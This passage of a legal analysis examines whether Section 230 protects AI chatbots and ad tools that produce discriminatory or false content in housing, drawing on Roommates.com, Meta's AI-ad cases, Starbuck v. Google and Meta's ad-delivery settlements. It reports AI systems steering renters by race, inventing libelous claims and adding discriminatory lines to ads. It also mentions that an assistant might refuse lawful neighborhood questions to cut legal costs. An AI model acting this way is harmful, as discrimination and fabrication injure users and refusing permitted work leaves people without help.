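The word "alleged" in the majority's test partly answers the dissent's main objection. A court can ask who supplied the content that the plaintiff says is illegal, without deciding whether the plaintiff is right. But a website may then lose Section 230 protection for content that is later found lawful, as happened to Roommates.com.

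### Craigslist

Three weeks before the Roommates.com ruling, the federal appeals court in Chicago decided a similar suit against Craigslist, a site for classified ads. In *Chicago Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Inc. v. Craigslist, Inc.*, Chief Judge Easterbrook (2008) wrote that the site received more than 30 million notices a month and had fewer than 30 people running it. Some of its housing notices said "NO MINORITIES" or "No children". A civil rights group argued that Craigslist was publishing these notices, or at least causing their publication, and the FHA forbids both.

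The publishing claim failed because users had written the notices and Craigslist could be liable only as their publisher, which Section 230 does not allow. Easterbrook also rejected the argument that Craigslist caused the notices by providing a place to post them. He wrote that one might as well say that people who save money cause bank robbery, since there would be no bank robberies without banks. Craigslist had not induced discriminatory ads by, for example, charging less for them.

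Easterbrook did not accept all of Craigslist's arguments. He pointed out that subsection (c)(1) does not contain the word "immunity", and he read it only as a bar on treating a service as the publisher or speaker of other people's words. But he sympathized with the difficulty of screening ads, since a filter that blocked the word "white" would also block a "red brick house with white trim". The plaintiffs had objected to an ad that mentioned a Catholic church and a Buddhist temple within a block, which Craigslist considered a description of the neighborhood. Easterbrook suggested that fair housing groups use the ads to find discriminating landlords and sue them instead.

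Kozinski said that Craigslist's listing form worked very much like the comments box on Roommates.com, so he considered the two rulings consistent. In case E, the rulings would probably protect the rental site where the landlord posts his "no children" advertisement. They would not protect the landlord, who supplied those words. Neither court had to consider software that wrote part of a landlord's ad.

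### The 2012 sequel

The 2008 ruling sent the Roommates.com case back to the trial court, which found that the site had violated the FHA and California law. The court ordered the company to stop the violations and awarded the fair housing groups $494,714.40 in legal fees. The company appealed, and *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommate.com, LLC* (Kozinski, 2012) threw out the judgment, the order and the fees.

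The FHA bans discrimination in the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which it defines as a building, or part of one, that serves as a residence for one or more families. Kozinski conceded that this could mean a single room, but then a dwelling might also be "a bottom bunk and half an armoire", and the government would be regulating whom people live with. That would raise a serious constitutional problem, because the Constitution protects intimate relationships, including the choice of a roommate. When a statute has two reasonable readings, courts prefer the one that avoids such a problem, so Kozinski took "dwelling" to mean an independent housing unit. Under that reading, the FHA allows people to choose roommates by sex or family status, and a site that helps them do it does not violate the Act. He read California's law the same way.

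Roommates.com lost immunity for several features but was not liable for any of them, on the narrow ground that the FHA does not cover shared homes. Kozinski wrote that if it did, the site's conduct would clearly violate it. The apartments in cases B, C and E are separate units, so the companies in those cases could not rely on the roommate ruling.

### Did the rulings weaken fair housing law?

Hans argues that they did, in combination with Section 230 itself. Courts have applied the FHA's ban on discriminatory advertising to newspapers since at least 1972. A newspaper that prints a "no children" ad can be liable, yet Section 230 would protect it if a user posted the same ad on its website. When renters moved from classified pages to websites, they entered a market that the FHA largely did not govern, and Hans suspects few of them noticed. He is also unconvinced by Easterbrook's advice to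 pursue the landlords, because underfunded civil rights groups are even less able than platforms to monitor so many ads.

The 2008 Roommates.com decision caused only part of the loss Hans describes. Most of it comes from Section 230 and the Craigslist decision, and Hans acknowledges that Roommates.com made it easier for plaintiffs to sue than earlier rulings had. He would amend Section 230(e) so that the advertising ban applied online, but he is unsure this would work. Platforms might stop carrying housing ads altogether, and he thinks the 2018 exception for sex trafficking seriously harmed sex workers.

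Defenders of broad immunity reply that its main value is ending weak cases early. Goldman (2012), in *Roommates.com Isn't Dealing in Illegal Content*, notes that the company first won in 2004 and that both sides then spent eight years and a great deal of money getting back to the same result. In his view, the 2008 ruling lets a plaintiff defeat immunity just by alleging that content is illegal, even when it isn't. The order in which the courts took the issues also added to the time and expense, since a 2004 ruling on the meaning of "dwelling" could have ended the case without any decision on immunity. Goldman also reports that most courts citing the 2008 decision had ruled for the defendant, so it had not set off the wave of successful suits that McKeown's warnings might suggest.

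Kozinski wrote in 2008 that Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability. In August 2026, in a case about social media addiction, a Ninth Circuit panel held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but not an immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company that loses on Section 230 early in a case therefore can't appeal right away. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to...*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that services of every size will find it harder to get suits dismissed early. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) treats the ruling as the latest of several that have weakened the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one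 question Meta needed answered*, points out that the panel did not decide how far Section 230 reaches. The ruling therefore doesn't make a chatbot company sued in California more likely to lose on Section 230 early in a case, but it does make such a loss more expensive.

### Which feature does a chat window resemble?

A chat window looks most like the Roommates.com comments box, because users can type anything into an empty field instead of choosing from a menu. The comparison fits the user's message better than the assistant's answer, since Roommates.com displayed comments as users wrote them, while an assistant replies with new text.

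The answer may be closer to the email filter. In case A, the assistant recommends different neighborhoods to a user who has mentioned being Black, so a protected characteristic affects what she sees, much as having children did on Roommates.com. However, nobody made her state her race, and nobody designed the assistant to sort neighborhoods by race. Kozinski relied heavily on Roommates.com having forced users to disclose protected characteristics and having built its filters around them. The company in case A could argue that its model is a neutral tool that handles every prompt the same way. The user could reply that she asked only for somewhere affordable that suited a job downtown, whereas the person searching in Kozinski's search engine example asks for a white roommate.

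A rental chatbot that refused to show any apartments until the user said whether she had children would look a lot like the Roommates.com questionnaire. One that only suggested she mention her family is harder to classify. Michael Risch, whose reply Goldman added to his 2008 commentary, defended the ruling because the site's questions were mandatory, but thought the right outcome was much less clear when a site only makes suggestions.

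For case E, the best comparison may be the editor who deletes the word "not". A court could see the assistant's added line about an adults-only building as a new discriminatory statement or as a restatement of the landlord's "no children". The 2008 disputes over profiles, filters and comments involved answers that users had chosen or words they had typed, but the landlord did not choose or type the added line.

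## Whether a chatbot's answer is someone else's information

Nobody typed the line about an adults-only building in case E, and nobody types most of what a chatbot tells its users. If the company's own software wrote an answer, no other provider supplied it, and Section 230 may not apply. The argument that it doesn't apply has four premises:

1. A language model composes new text in reply to a prompt.
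2. Composing text is creating or developing information.
3. The company that runs the model is responsible, at least in part, for the text.
4. Under Section 230, anyone partly responsible for creating or developing information is a provider of it.

If all four are true, a chatbot's answer is at least partly the company's own information, and Section 230 is no defense to a suit over that answer.

Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when someone challenges content that ChatGPT created, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar suggestion during a Supreme Court argument that year, as GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor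 Eugene Volokh discusses why the law does not protect AI-generated content. None of these views binds a court. Gorsuch spoke during Gonzalez v. Google, a case about YouTube's recommendations, and the Court resolved it without deciding what Section 230 covers.

### Other people's text

A company could dispute the first premise by arguing that its model only rearranges what other people wrote. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, expects AI companies to call this a "remix". Baughman, who represents a plaintiff suing Google over its chatbot, replies that the argument should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Her example is a suit in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, alleges that Google's AI Overview, an AI-written response to a search, falsely told potential customers that the state attorney general had sued the company, and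 cited sources that contained no such claim. She also cites Volokh's point that people build sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and are still liable for libel.

These replies fit libel better than discrimination. In case A, every neighborhood on the list is real, and people have probably described each one online as affordable and close to downtown. Even the link between Black residents and particular neighborhoods may come from text that other people wrote. But the assistant, not a website, chose those neighborhoods for this renter, so if the choice is the information she complains about, the assistant created that information.

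The second premise is too broad, because under the material contribution test a company loses immunity only if it helped make the content unlawful. If a chatbot writes three sentences of its own about an apartment and then repeats a landlord's "no children", it has written most of the answer but not the unlawful part. The argument against immunity therefore works only when the model wrote the part that the plaintiff says is illegal.

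Sometimes compiling information is itself the illegal act. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling against LiveRamp, a data company accused of compiling files on the plaintiffs for sale. The court treated LiveRamp as a provider of those files because it was partly responsible for creating them. Goldman dislikes the court's statement that a company loses protection when it "shapes" content. The word is vague, since a website that trims or sorts posts could also be shaping them.

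### Who is responsible for what a model writes?

Reason suggests that the chatbot itself may be the other "information content provider", because Google trains Gemini and sets limits on it but can't predict every reply. The statutory definition covers only a "person or entity", and a chatbot is currently neither. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, which could complicate the question. Volokh warned in 2023 that immunity for libelous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

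Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, also rejects the idea that a chatbot is an independent speaker. She told Reason that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions, which makes the companies at least partial creators of the output. She may overstate the control, since probably no developer intended the racial steering that Samad and colleagues measured. But the definition of a content provider depends on responsibility for creating information and does not mention intent.

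Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat a model and the person prompting it as "some kind of co-creators", according to Reason. Sharing authorship would not restore the company's protection under the current wording, because the definition includes anyone responsible "in part". But Miers finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when it has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them, and she expects that generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

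In *Generative AI Meets Section 230*, Cistulli treats whether the existing law covers AI-generated text as an open question, but argues against removing protection wholesale because large companies can absorb the cost of lawsuits and compliance, while startups often can't. She proposes obligations that grow with a company's capacity and with the risk its system poses. Her proposal and Miers's are mainly about what the law should be, but a court deciding a case today would have to work with the 1996 wording.

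Search engines give companies a better argument under that wording. Ryan explains in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that Google generally isn't liable for simply retrieving and displaying harmful material it did not create. Cistulli cites Marshall's Locksmith v. Google, a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, for the same point. A search snippet copies a few lines from a page, but a chatbot that searches the web retrieves other people's pages and then writes its own account of them.

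*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, draws roughly this distinction, saying that a product's defense is stronger the closer it stays to organizing what users wrote. The firm warns that a chatbot may lose protection when it synthesizes a user's data to give advice. Case D fits that description well, because the borrower's banks supplied his balances and debts, but none of them advised him against a standard mortgage.

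### The Meta advertising suits

American courts have come closest to addressing this question in suits over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta gives advertisers software that rewrites and illustrates their ads, so judges have had to consider whose words the finished ads contain.

In Forrest v. Meta (2024), a prominent businessman sued Meta after scammers impersonated him in ads for sham cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta decides how finished ads look and offers AI tools that adjust them to attract more clicks. A federal judge in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because there was a factual dispute about Meta's role in creating the ads.

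Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the same court followed that decision in Bouck v. Meta on March 24, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* quotes his opinion at length. The plaintiffs had clicked on ads for investment groups, joined the groups on WhatsApp, and bought shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. They alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. One selects images and a layout, another combines pictures and text in new ways, and a third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images. In their complaint, they counted at least 86 versions of ads featuring a Bank of America strategist who had nothing to do with the scheme.

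Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything offensive. Seeborg disagreed, citing an experiment in which a Reuters journalist prompted Advantage+ Creative to create an ad asking people whether they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The tool returned ads with those words but also wrote new ads, including one that opened "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady weekly income. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without a scammer's inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

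On the same day, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, which concerned the same kind of stock scam. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. He considered the algorithms neutral tools that the scammers had chosen to misuse, so Section 230 applied. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads. Seeborg reached the opposite result in the other case because its plaintiffs accused Meta of writing the fraudulent ads.

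Goldman reads Bouck broadly in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. On this reading, Section 230 would still cover text that a model repeats word for word from its index or from the user, but not text that it newly creates, which would leave most chatbot answers unprotected. Bouck is weak support for such a broad rule, because Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other judges can disagree with him. He also accepted the idea from Forrest that adjusting an ad's appearance can be enough to lose protection. This is hard to reconcile with Roommates.com, because a better layout doesn't make a false statement more false. His reasoning about generated text is more persuasive, since the new sentences were themselves fraudulent.

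In another part of the ruling, Seeborg wrote that a jury could infer that Meta knew about the fraud because such absurd ads had passed its automated review. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review. The Prodigy ruling that prompted Section 230 had created a similar penalty.

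The plaintiffs in Bouck also alleged that Meta's tools had violated California's Unruh Civil Rights Act by targeting them with ads featuring people of their own race or national origin. Seeborg rejected the claim because the Act forbids businesses to exclude people, and these plaintiffs objected to being included. A borrower who complained only that an assistant had shown him expensive lenders could lose under the Act for the same reason. The user in case D could also complain that the assistant told him not to apply for a standard mortgage.

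Seeborg eventually dismissed the Bouck plaintiffs' suit in June 2026 under a federal law that blocks certain state-law class actions involving securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the ads, the plaintiffs were suing over Meta's own false statements, and their claims belonged under securities law. Another judge in the same court agreed in July and held that the law barred two similar suits.

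A housing plaintiff would not run into this problem. Showing that a company had written a discriminatory advertisement would help her case, because the Fair Housing Act forbids making such advertisements as well as publishing them. But a higher court may never approve Seeborg's March ruling, since Meta won and has no reason to appeal.

### Recommending what other people made

Suddeth follows Dyroff v. Ultimate Software, a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit protected a social network's group recommendations and notifications. The same year, in Force v. Facebook, the federal appeals court in New York protected algorithms that had suggested Hamas content to users. According to Crowell & Moring, both courts regarded the algorithms as content-neutral.

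The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took a different view in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). TikTok's algorithm had used a child's demographics and online activity to choose videos for her "For You Page", including one of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, although someone else had made the video, and denied TikTok Section 230 protection for it.

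A New York state appeals court rejected that approach in Patterson v. Meta in 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court warned that companies would face practically unlimited liability if they lost protection whenever an algorithm selected content. This is a serious objection to Anderson, because every large website has to select and order what it shows users.

Even the rulings that protect recommendations may offer little protection to a general assistant. In each of these cases, another person had made the post or video, and the company had decided who would see it. When an assistant tells a renter to try a particular neighborhood, it may not be passing on anything another person posted. A listings app is in a stronger position because landlords wrote the listings it displays.

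Companies that use AI only to remove content face less legal risk. In December 2024, according to Crowell & Moring, a federal judge in Northern California held that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. On that reasoning, a rental site could use a model to search for "no children" ads without becoming the author of any the model missed.

### Lawsuits over chatbots' own statements

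Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for libel in October 2025. He listed 22 statements by its AI products, including false reports that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had taken part in the January 6 riot. Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, had not shown that Google knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and had not properly alleged harm. In July 2026 a Delaware judge rejected all three arguments and refused to dismiss the suit, applying the state's lenient rule that a claim survives if success is possible (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

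The opinion does not discuss Section 230. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams wrote that she did not need to examine the novel issues in depth. The ruling shows that a suit over a chatbot's words can reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. It leaves open whether Section 230 would have stopped the suit if Google had relied on it.

Starbuck alleged that Google's AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Google argued that he had obtained the admission through manipulative prompts, but Adams would not disregard it before discovery, because it was at least possible that the AI understood its own design. A renter who suspects discrimination could likewise ask an assistant why it picked mostly Black neighborhoods for her and quote the reply in her complaint. The reply would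 be weak evidence, since a model can invent an explanation, but in Delaware it might help her reach discovery, where she could get better evidence.

Baughman wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. She has an interest in the question, as one of Starbuck's lawyers. But in August, after the rulings in Bouck and Starbuck, Crowell & Moring, which was advising platforms on how to keep their protection, still described whether Section 230 applies as an issue of first impression when a product evaluates, transforms or summarizes content.

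### A German court on AI Overviews

A court in Munich has answered a similar question under German law, which has no equivalent of Section 230's broad wording. In May 2026 it prohibited Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies. The claims appeared in an AI Overview, which described one company as known for dubious business practices and linked both to unrelated firms. The first source it cited mentioned neither publisher. The editorial headnotes to the judgment, LG München I (2026), describe such overviews as the search company's own content and not mere search results.

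PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports the court's three reasons. The overviews presented material in their own words and structure. They also contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the court gave this point the most weight. Finally, the publishers could not sue the source websites over claims those websites had never made, so protecting Google would have left the publishers without an adequate remedy.

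Google relied on German precedents that had protected search results and, in part, autocomplete, which suggests ways to finish a search. In 2013 Germany's highest civil court had held that a search company must act on unlawful suggestions only after someone notifies it. The Munich judges distinguished overviews from autocomplete because an overview gives a complete answer rather than suggesting a question. They also considered overviews less necessary than search engines, since links already make the internet usable, and rejected Google's argument that users know to check the links.

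The renter in case A could use most of this reasoning, because she received an answer that had not appeared on any website and she has no other author to sue. But the court's most important point would not help her much, because a discriminatory list of neighborhoods may contain no false statements.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the Munich order alongside related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm and sees German courts converging on liability. But the order is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management (2026). American judges do not have to follow any of these rulings, though they can at most borrow an argument about why a written answer differs from a page of links.

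### What a defense to liability costs

After *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), it will now cost American companies more to argue over who authored a chatbot's answer in the Ninth Circuit, where many of them have their headquarters. The case arose from thousands of lawsuits alleging that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect young users. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed before trial.

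A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment. Courts make a narrow exception for rulings that an appeal after trial could not fix, such as a refusal to recognize a party's immunity from being tried. Meta argued that Section 230 grants that kind of immunity because subsection (e)(3) provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen read those words as a rule about which state laws Section 230 overrides. She described the protection in subsection (c)(1) as a defense and pointed out that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to have directly considered the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

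A company can still ask a trial judge to dismiss a suit at the start, as Meta did successfully in Suddeth. If the judge refuses, the company needs special permission to appeal immediately, which the trial judge in the addiction litigation had earlier denied Meta. Without permission, a company must pay for discovery and perhaps a trial before a higher court considers its Section 230 defense. Companies that generate text are especially likely to face these costs, because the courts in Forrest and Bouck both treated authorship as a factual dispute, which a judge usually can't resolve from the complaint alone.

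Discovery also matters more to a plaintiff alleging discrimination than to one alleging libel. Starbuck could read what the chatbot had written about him, but the renter in case A needs the company's logs. If her suit survives a motion to dismiss, she can demand them, and the company may prefer to settle.

Cope expects the ruling to encourage online services to take down users' speech to avoid such expenses. Techdirt counts more than 3,000 suits that can now go forward against social media companies. Supporters of the plaintiffs see the ruling as an improvement. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) treats it as a setback for technology companies that had tried to appeal too early. Both sides are talking about services that host other people's posts. A chatbot company has no such posts to take down, but it could save money by having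 its assistant refuse questions about neighborhoods, including lawful questions.

### From quoting a listing to writing one

A housing chatbot may quote a landlord's listing, summarize it, rank it against others, recommend a neighborhood or draft a new advertisement. These tasks involve increasing amounts of judgment or new text, but a court following the material contribution test would decide whether Section 230 applies by looking at the source of the unlawful part rather than the amount.

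Of the tasks a chatbot performs, quoting is the safest for the platform. If a landlord's listing includes "no children" and the chatbot repeats those words exactly, the landlord supplied the unlawful part, much as Craigslist's users did. Even under Goldman's broad reading of Bouck, word-for-word repetition remains protected.

A chatbot's summary of a listing may or may not count as someone else's information. If the chatbot shortens "we do not accept families with children" to "adults only," the meaning is the same, so the company can compare itself to an editor who corrects the spelling in a libelous message. But if the listing mentioned only a quiet building and the summary described it as unsuitable for families, the landlord's listing would have been lawful and the model would have added the discrimination. Crowell & Moring warns that even a summary of users' reviews may count as new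 content. A company could more easily defend a summary if it had kept the original listing and could show that the restriction was already there.

A company may lose its protection for ranking listings, even though ranking produces no new text. In case B, landlords wrote the listings and the user complains about their order. A company sued in California would cite Dyroff and argue that its software ranks homes for everyone in the same way. The user would compare the ranking to the Roommates.com emails, which left out rooms because of a protected characteristic. Her comparison works only if her national origin affected the order, and Lo's results suggest that two lists may differ by chance. In Pennsylvania she could also rely on Anderson, since the app used information about her to select what it showed her. If the chatbot added a sentence explaining why certain buildings would suit someone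 from her country, the company would have trouble attributing that sentence to a landlord.

The recommendations in cases A and D are further from the content that Section 230 protects. The assistant in case A chose the neighborhoods, and the one in case D decided that the borrower should not apply for a standard mortgage. Both assistants used facts supplied by other people and responded to prompts the users wrote, but neither user asked for a discriminatory answer. The companies' best remaining argument is that the model is a neutral tool. That would be an odd use of "neutral", because the complaint in both cases is that the tool gave a different answer to a person of another race or to someone from a whiter neighborhood.

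Case C differs because the landlord did not build the chatbot. As a user of the vendor's service, the landlord might argue that the vendor was the other information content provider. Proof that the vendor's model wrote the answer would then help the landlord and hurt the vendor. The argument has two weaknesses. The landlord put the chatbot on its own website to answer applicants on its behalf, which may make it partly responsible for the answers. The mother also complains that she was never offered a tour, and withholding a tour is conduct toward an applicant, not just a published statement. The companies in case B could blame each other in a similar way, but if they designed the app together, as Zillow and OpenAI did, each may be partly responsible.

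Case E is the hardest because the landlord and the model both wrote discriminatory words. The landlord asked for "no children", and the company can fairly attribute those words to him. But the model added the line about a peaceful, adults-only building. This closely resembles what happened in the Reuters experiment in Bouck, where the tool repeated the journalist's promise of high returns and then wrote fraudulent lines of its own. On Seeborg's reasoning, the company created the new line, even though the landlord inspired it.

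The company could reply that the advertisement was already unlawful and that the model added nothing important. A parent who has read "no children" will probably give up before the next line, whereas in Bouck a second false promise might have persuaded someone whom the first had not. But the scammers' own promises in Bouck were already fraudulent, and Seeborg still counted the generated ones against Meta. The added line would also matter if the landlord later deleted "no children" and left the rest, because the model would then have written the only discriminatory words in the advertisement. The company could not use Miers's point about users who defeat reasonable safeguards, because this landlord asked openly and the assistant complied.

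Small changes to his request could change the result. If he had pasted in a finished advertisement and asked the assistant to fix the grammar, Section 230 would probably protect the company. If he had asked only for an advertisement that would appeal to young professionals, and the model had added "no children", the company could hardly argue that the words were someone else's. For a request between those two, a judge following Bouck would probably let the suit continue and leave the question of who contributed what until after discovery.

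## The Facebook advertising cases and settlements

When a landlord advertises on Facebook, the landlord writes the ad and Facebook decides who sees it. Civil rights groups and the federal government have challenged Facebook (whose parent company is now called Meta) over that decision, arguing that its software keeps housing ads from some people because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. The disputes led to two settlements and a few rulings on Section 230. They are relevant to chatbots because the ads themselves were often lawful, and the alleged discrimination lay in who received them. The renter in case A makes a similar complaint about which neighborhoods she heard about.

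### Three ways to miss an ad

Until December 2019, a landlord advertising on Facebook in the United States could choose an audience by age, gender or ZIP code and exclude everyone else. Avoiding certain ZIP codes could keep an ad out of mostly Black neighborhoods even if its wording wasn't discriminatory. The Justice Department later called this practice "trait-based targeting", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department finalizes compliance metrics for Meta's (formerly Facebook) target advertising system* (2023).

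An advertiser could also give Facebook a list of existing customers and ask it to find similar people, known as a lookalike audience. If nearly all of a landlord's tenants are white, the lookalike audience may be mostly white too, even though nobody mentioned race.

The third mechanism operates even when the advertiser wants to reach everyone. A typical budget pays for only some of the people who fit the advertiser's criteria, so Facebook has to choose among them. Whenever someone's feed has room for an ad, Facebook holds an automated auction among the ads aimed at that person. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an ad's total value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance that the person will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants, plus a score for the ad's quality. Facebook's models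 estimate that chance. If they predict that men are more likely to click on an ad, Facebook will show it to men more often.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 by running different ads with identical targeting and comparing who saw them. Their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, according to Brody's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (2025). Their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and their ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Because the targeting was identical, the differences had to come from how Facebook delivered the ads. Imana and colleagues credit the study as the first to separate the effects of Facebook's delivery from those of advertisers' choices.

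Meta responds that it shows people the ads most relevant to them. Some of the skew may reflect real differences in what people click on. But researchers at the University of Southern California ran the same job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn, and only Facebook's delivery had a statistically significant gender bias, so a large platform can apparently avoid it. Brody also doubts that average interest is a legal excuse. He cites Henderson v. United States, a 1950 railroad case in which the Supreme Court held that low demand among Black passengers did not justify denying service to one of them.

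### The 2019 and 2022 settlements

In March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for software developers, describes the restrictions that followed and links them to a "historic settlement agreement". Since December 2019, anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit to people in the United States has had to declare these ads and accept a limited set of targeting options. As of May 2026, these advertisers could not use lookalike audiences or choose people by age, gender or ZIP code, and any area they targeted had to extend at least 15 miles around a chosen point. Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to look for advertisers who fail to declare their ads.

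These rules mostly restricted advertisers and did little about Facebook's own algorithms. For a time, Facebook offered housing advertisers a tool called Special Ad Audiences, which also searched for people similar to existing customers. Imana and colleagues report that an outside audit found persistent demographic bias in it, despite the measures in the 2019 settlement.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which investigates complaints under the FHA, formally charged Facebook with discrimination in the same month as the first settlement. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on June 21, 2022, with a settlement ready. A federal court in New York approved the settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the complaint alleged that Meta discriminated based on all seven characteristics protected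 by the FHA and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on them.

Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed at the time. It stopped offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and promised not to give housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics. The most demanding term required it to build a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees housing ads.

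Meta did not admit that it had broken the law. The court approved the settlement without deciding whether skewed ad delivery violates the FHA or whether Section 230 would have protected Meta, so a renter suing a chatbot company can't cite it as precedent on either question. The renter could still use it to rebut a claim that nobody can measure or reduce this kind of discrimination, because Meta agreed to do both.

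### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta launched the Variance Reduction System for US housing ads in January 2023. In Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, the company describes its aim as making the audience that sees an ad more like the audience that was eligible to see it. Imana and colleagues explain the calculation, which has four steps:

1. The system identifies the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. It takes a sample of these people and works out what share of all their ad views went to each group. This is the eligible ratio.
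2. Once the ad has run for a while, the system counts its impressions, meaning the number of times anyone has seen it, and works out each group's share of those. This is the delivery ratio.
3. It compares the two ratios. The difference, which Meta calls variance, is half the sum of the gaps for all groups: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_g |\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g|$.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bid in later auctions to bring the ratios closer together, then measures again.

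Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%. Each group's share is off by 10 percentage points, and half the sum of the two gaps is 10%. This is the share of all impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Users report their sex to Meta, but Meta does not ask their race. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, then adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy. The part of the system that adjusts bids uses the latest group measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad to predict which adjustment would reduce the gap. It never receives an individual's race or sex.

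The settlement required Meta to meet variance limits on only a share of its housing ads. In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the percentage that had to stay within a variance of 10% and a lower percentage that had to stay within 5%. The table gives these targets and the results for May to August 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer.

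| Variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in that period, and Guidehouse had also found it above the required levels in the first report, in June 2023. But Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the data. Guidehouse recalculated the percentages from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same results. It also tested the method on artificial data and examined whether small samples or missing users could have changed the outcome. These checks are good evidence that Meta calculated the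 percentages correctly, but weaker evidence about who saw the ads, because Guidehouse ran no test ads.

### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues ran six test ads, for products including golf, a hair product and university courses, each with and without the system. They turned the system on by labeling an ad as housing. Their audiences came from North Carolina voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

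The researchers had no access to Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This method favors the system because it compares the system's results with their own average. Even so, the audiences for ads as different as those for golf and the hair product were much more similar in racial makeup with the system on, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

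Meta's system made ad delivery more balanced, but the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.0% more. In four of six tests of the hair product ad, both of the groups being compared were worse off. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down", because it makes groups more equal without giving anyone more opportunities. They also tried splitting an ad's budget instead, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so the losses were avoidable.

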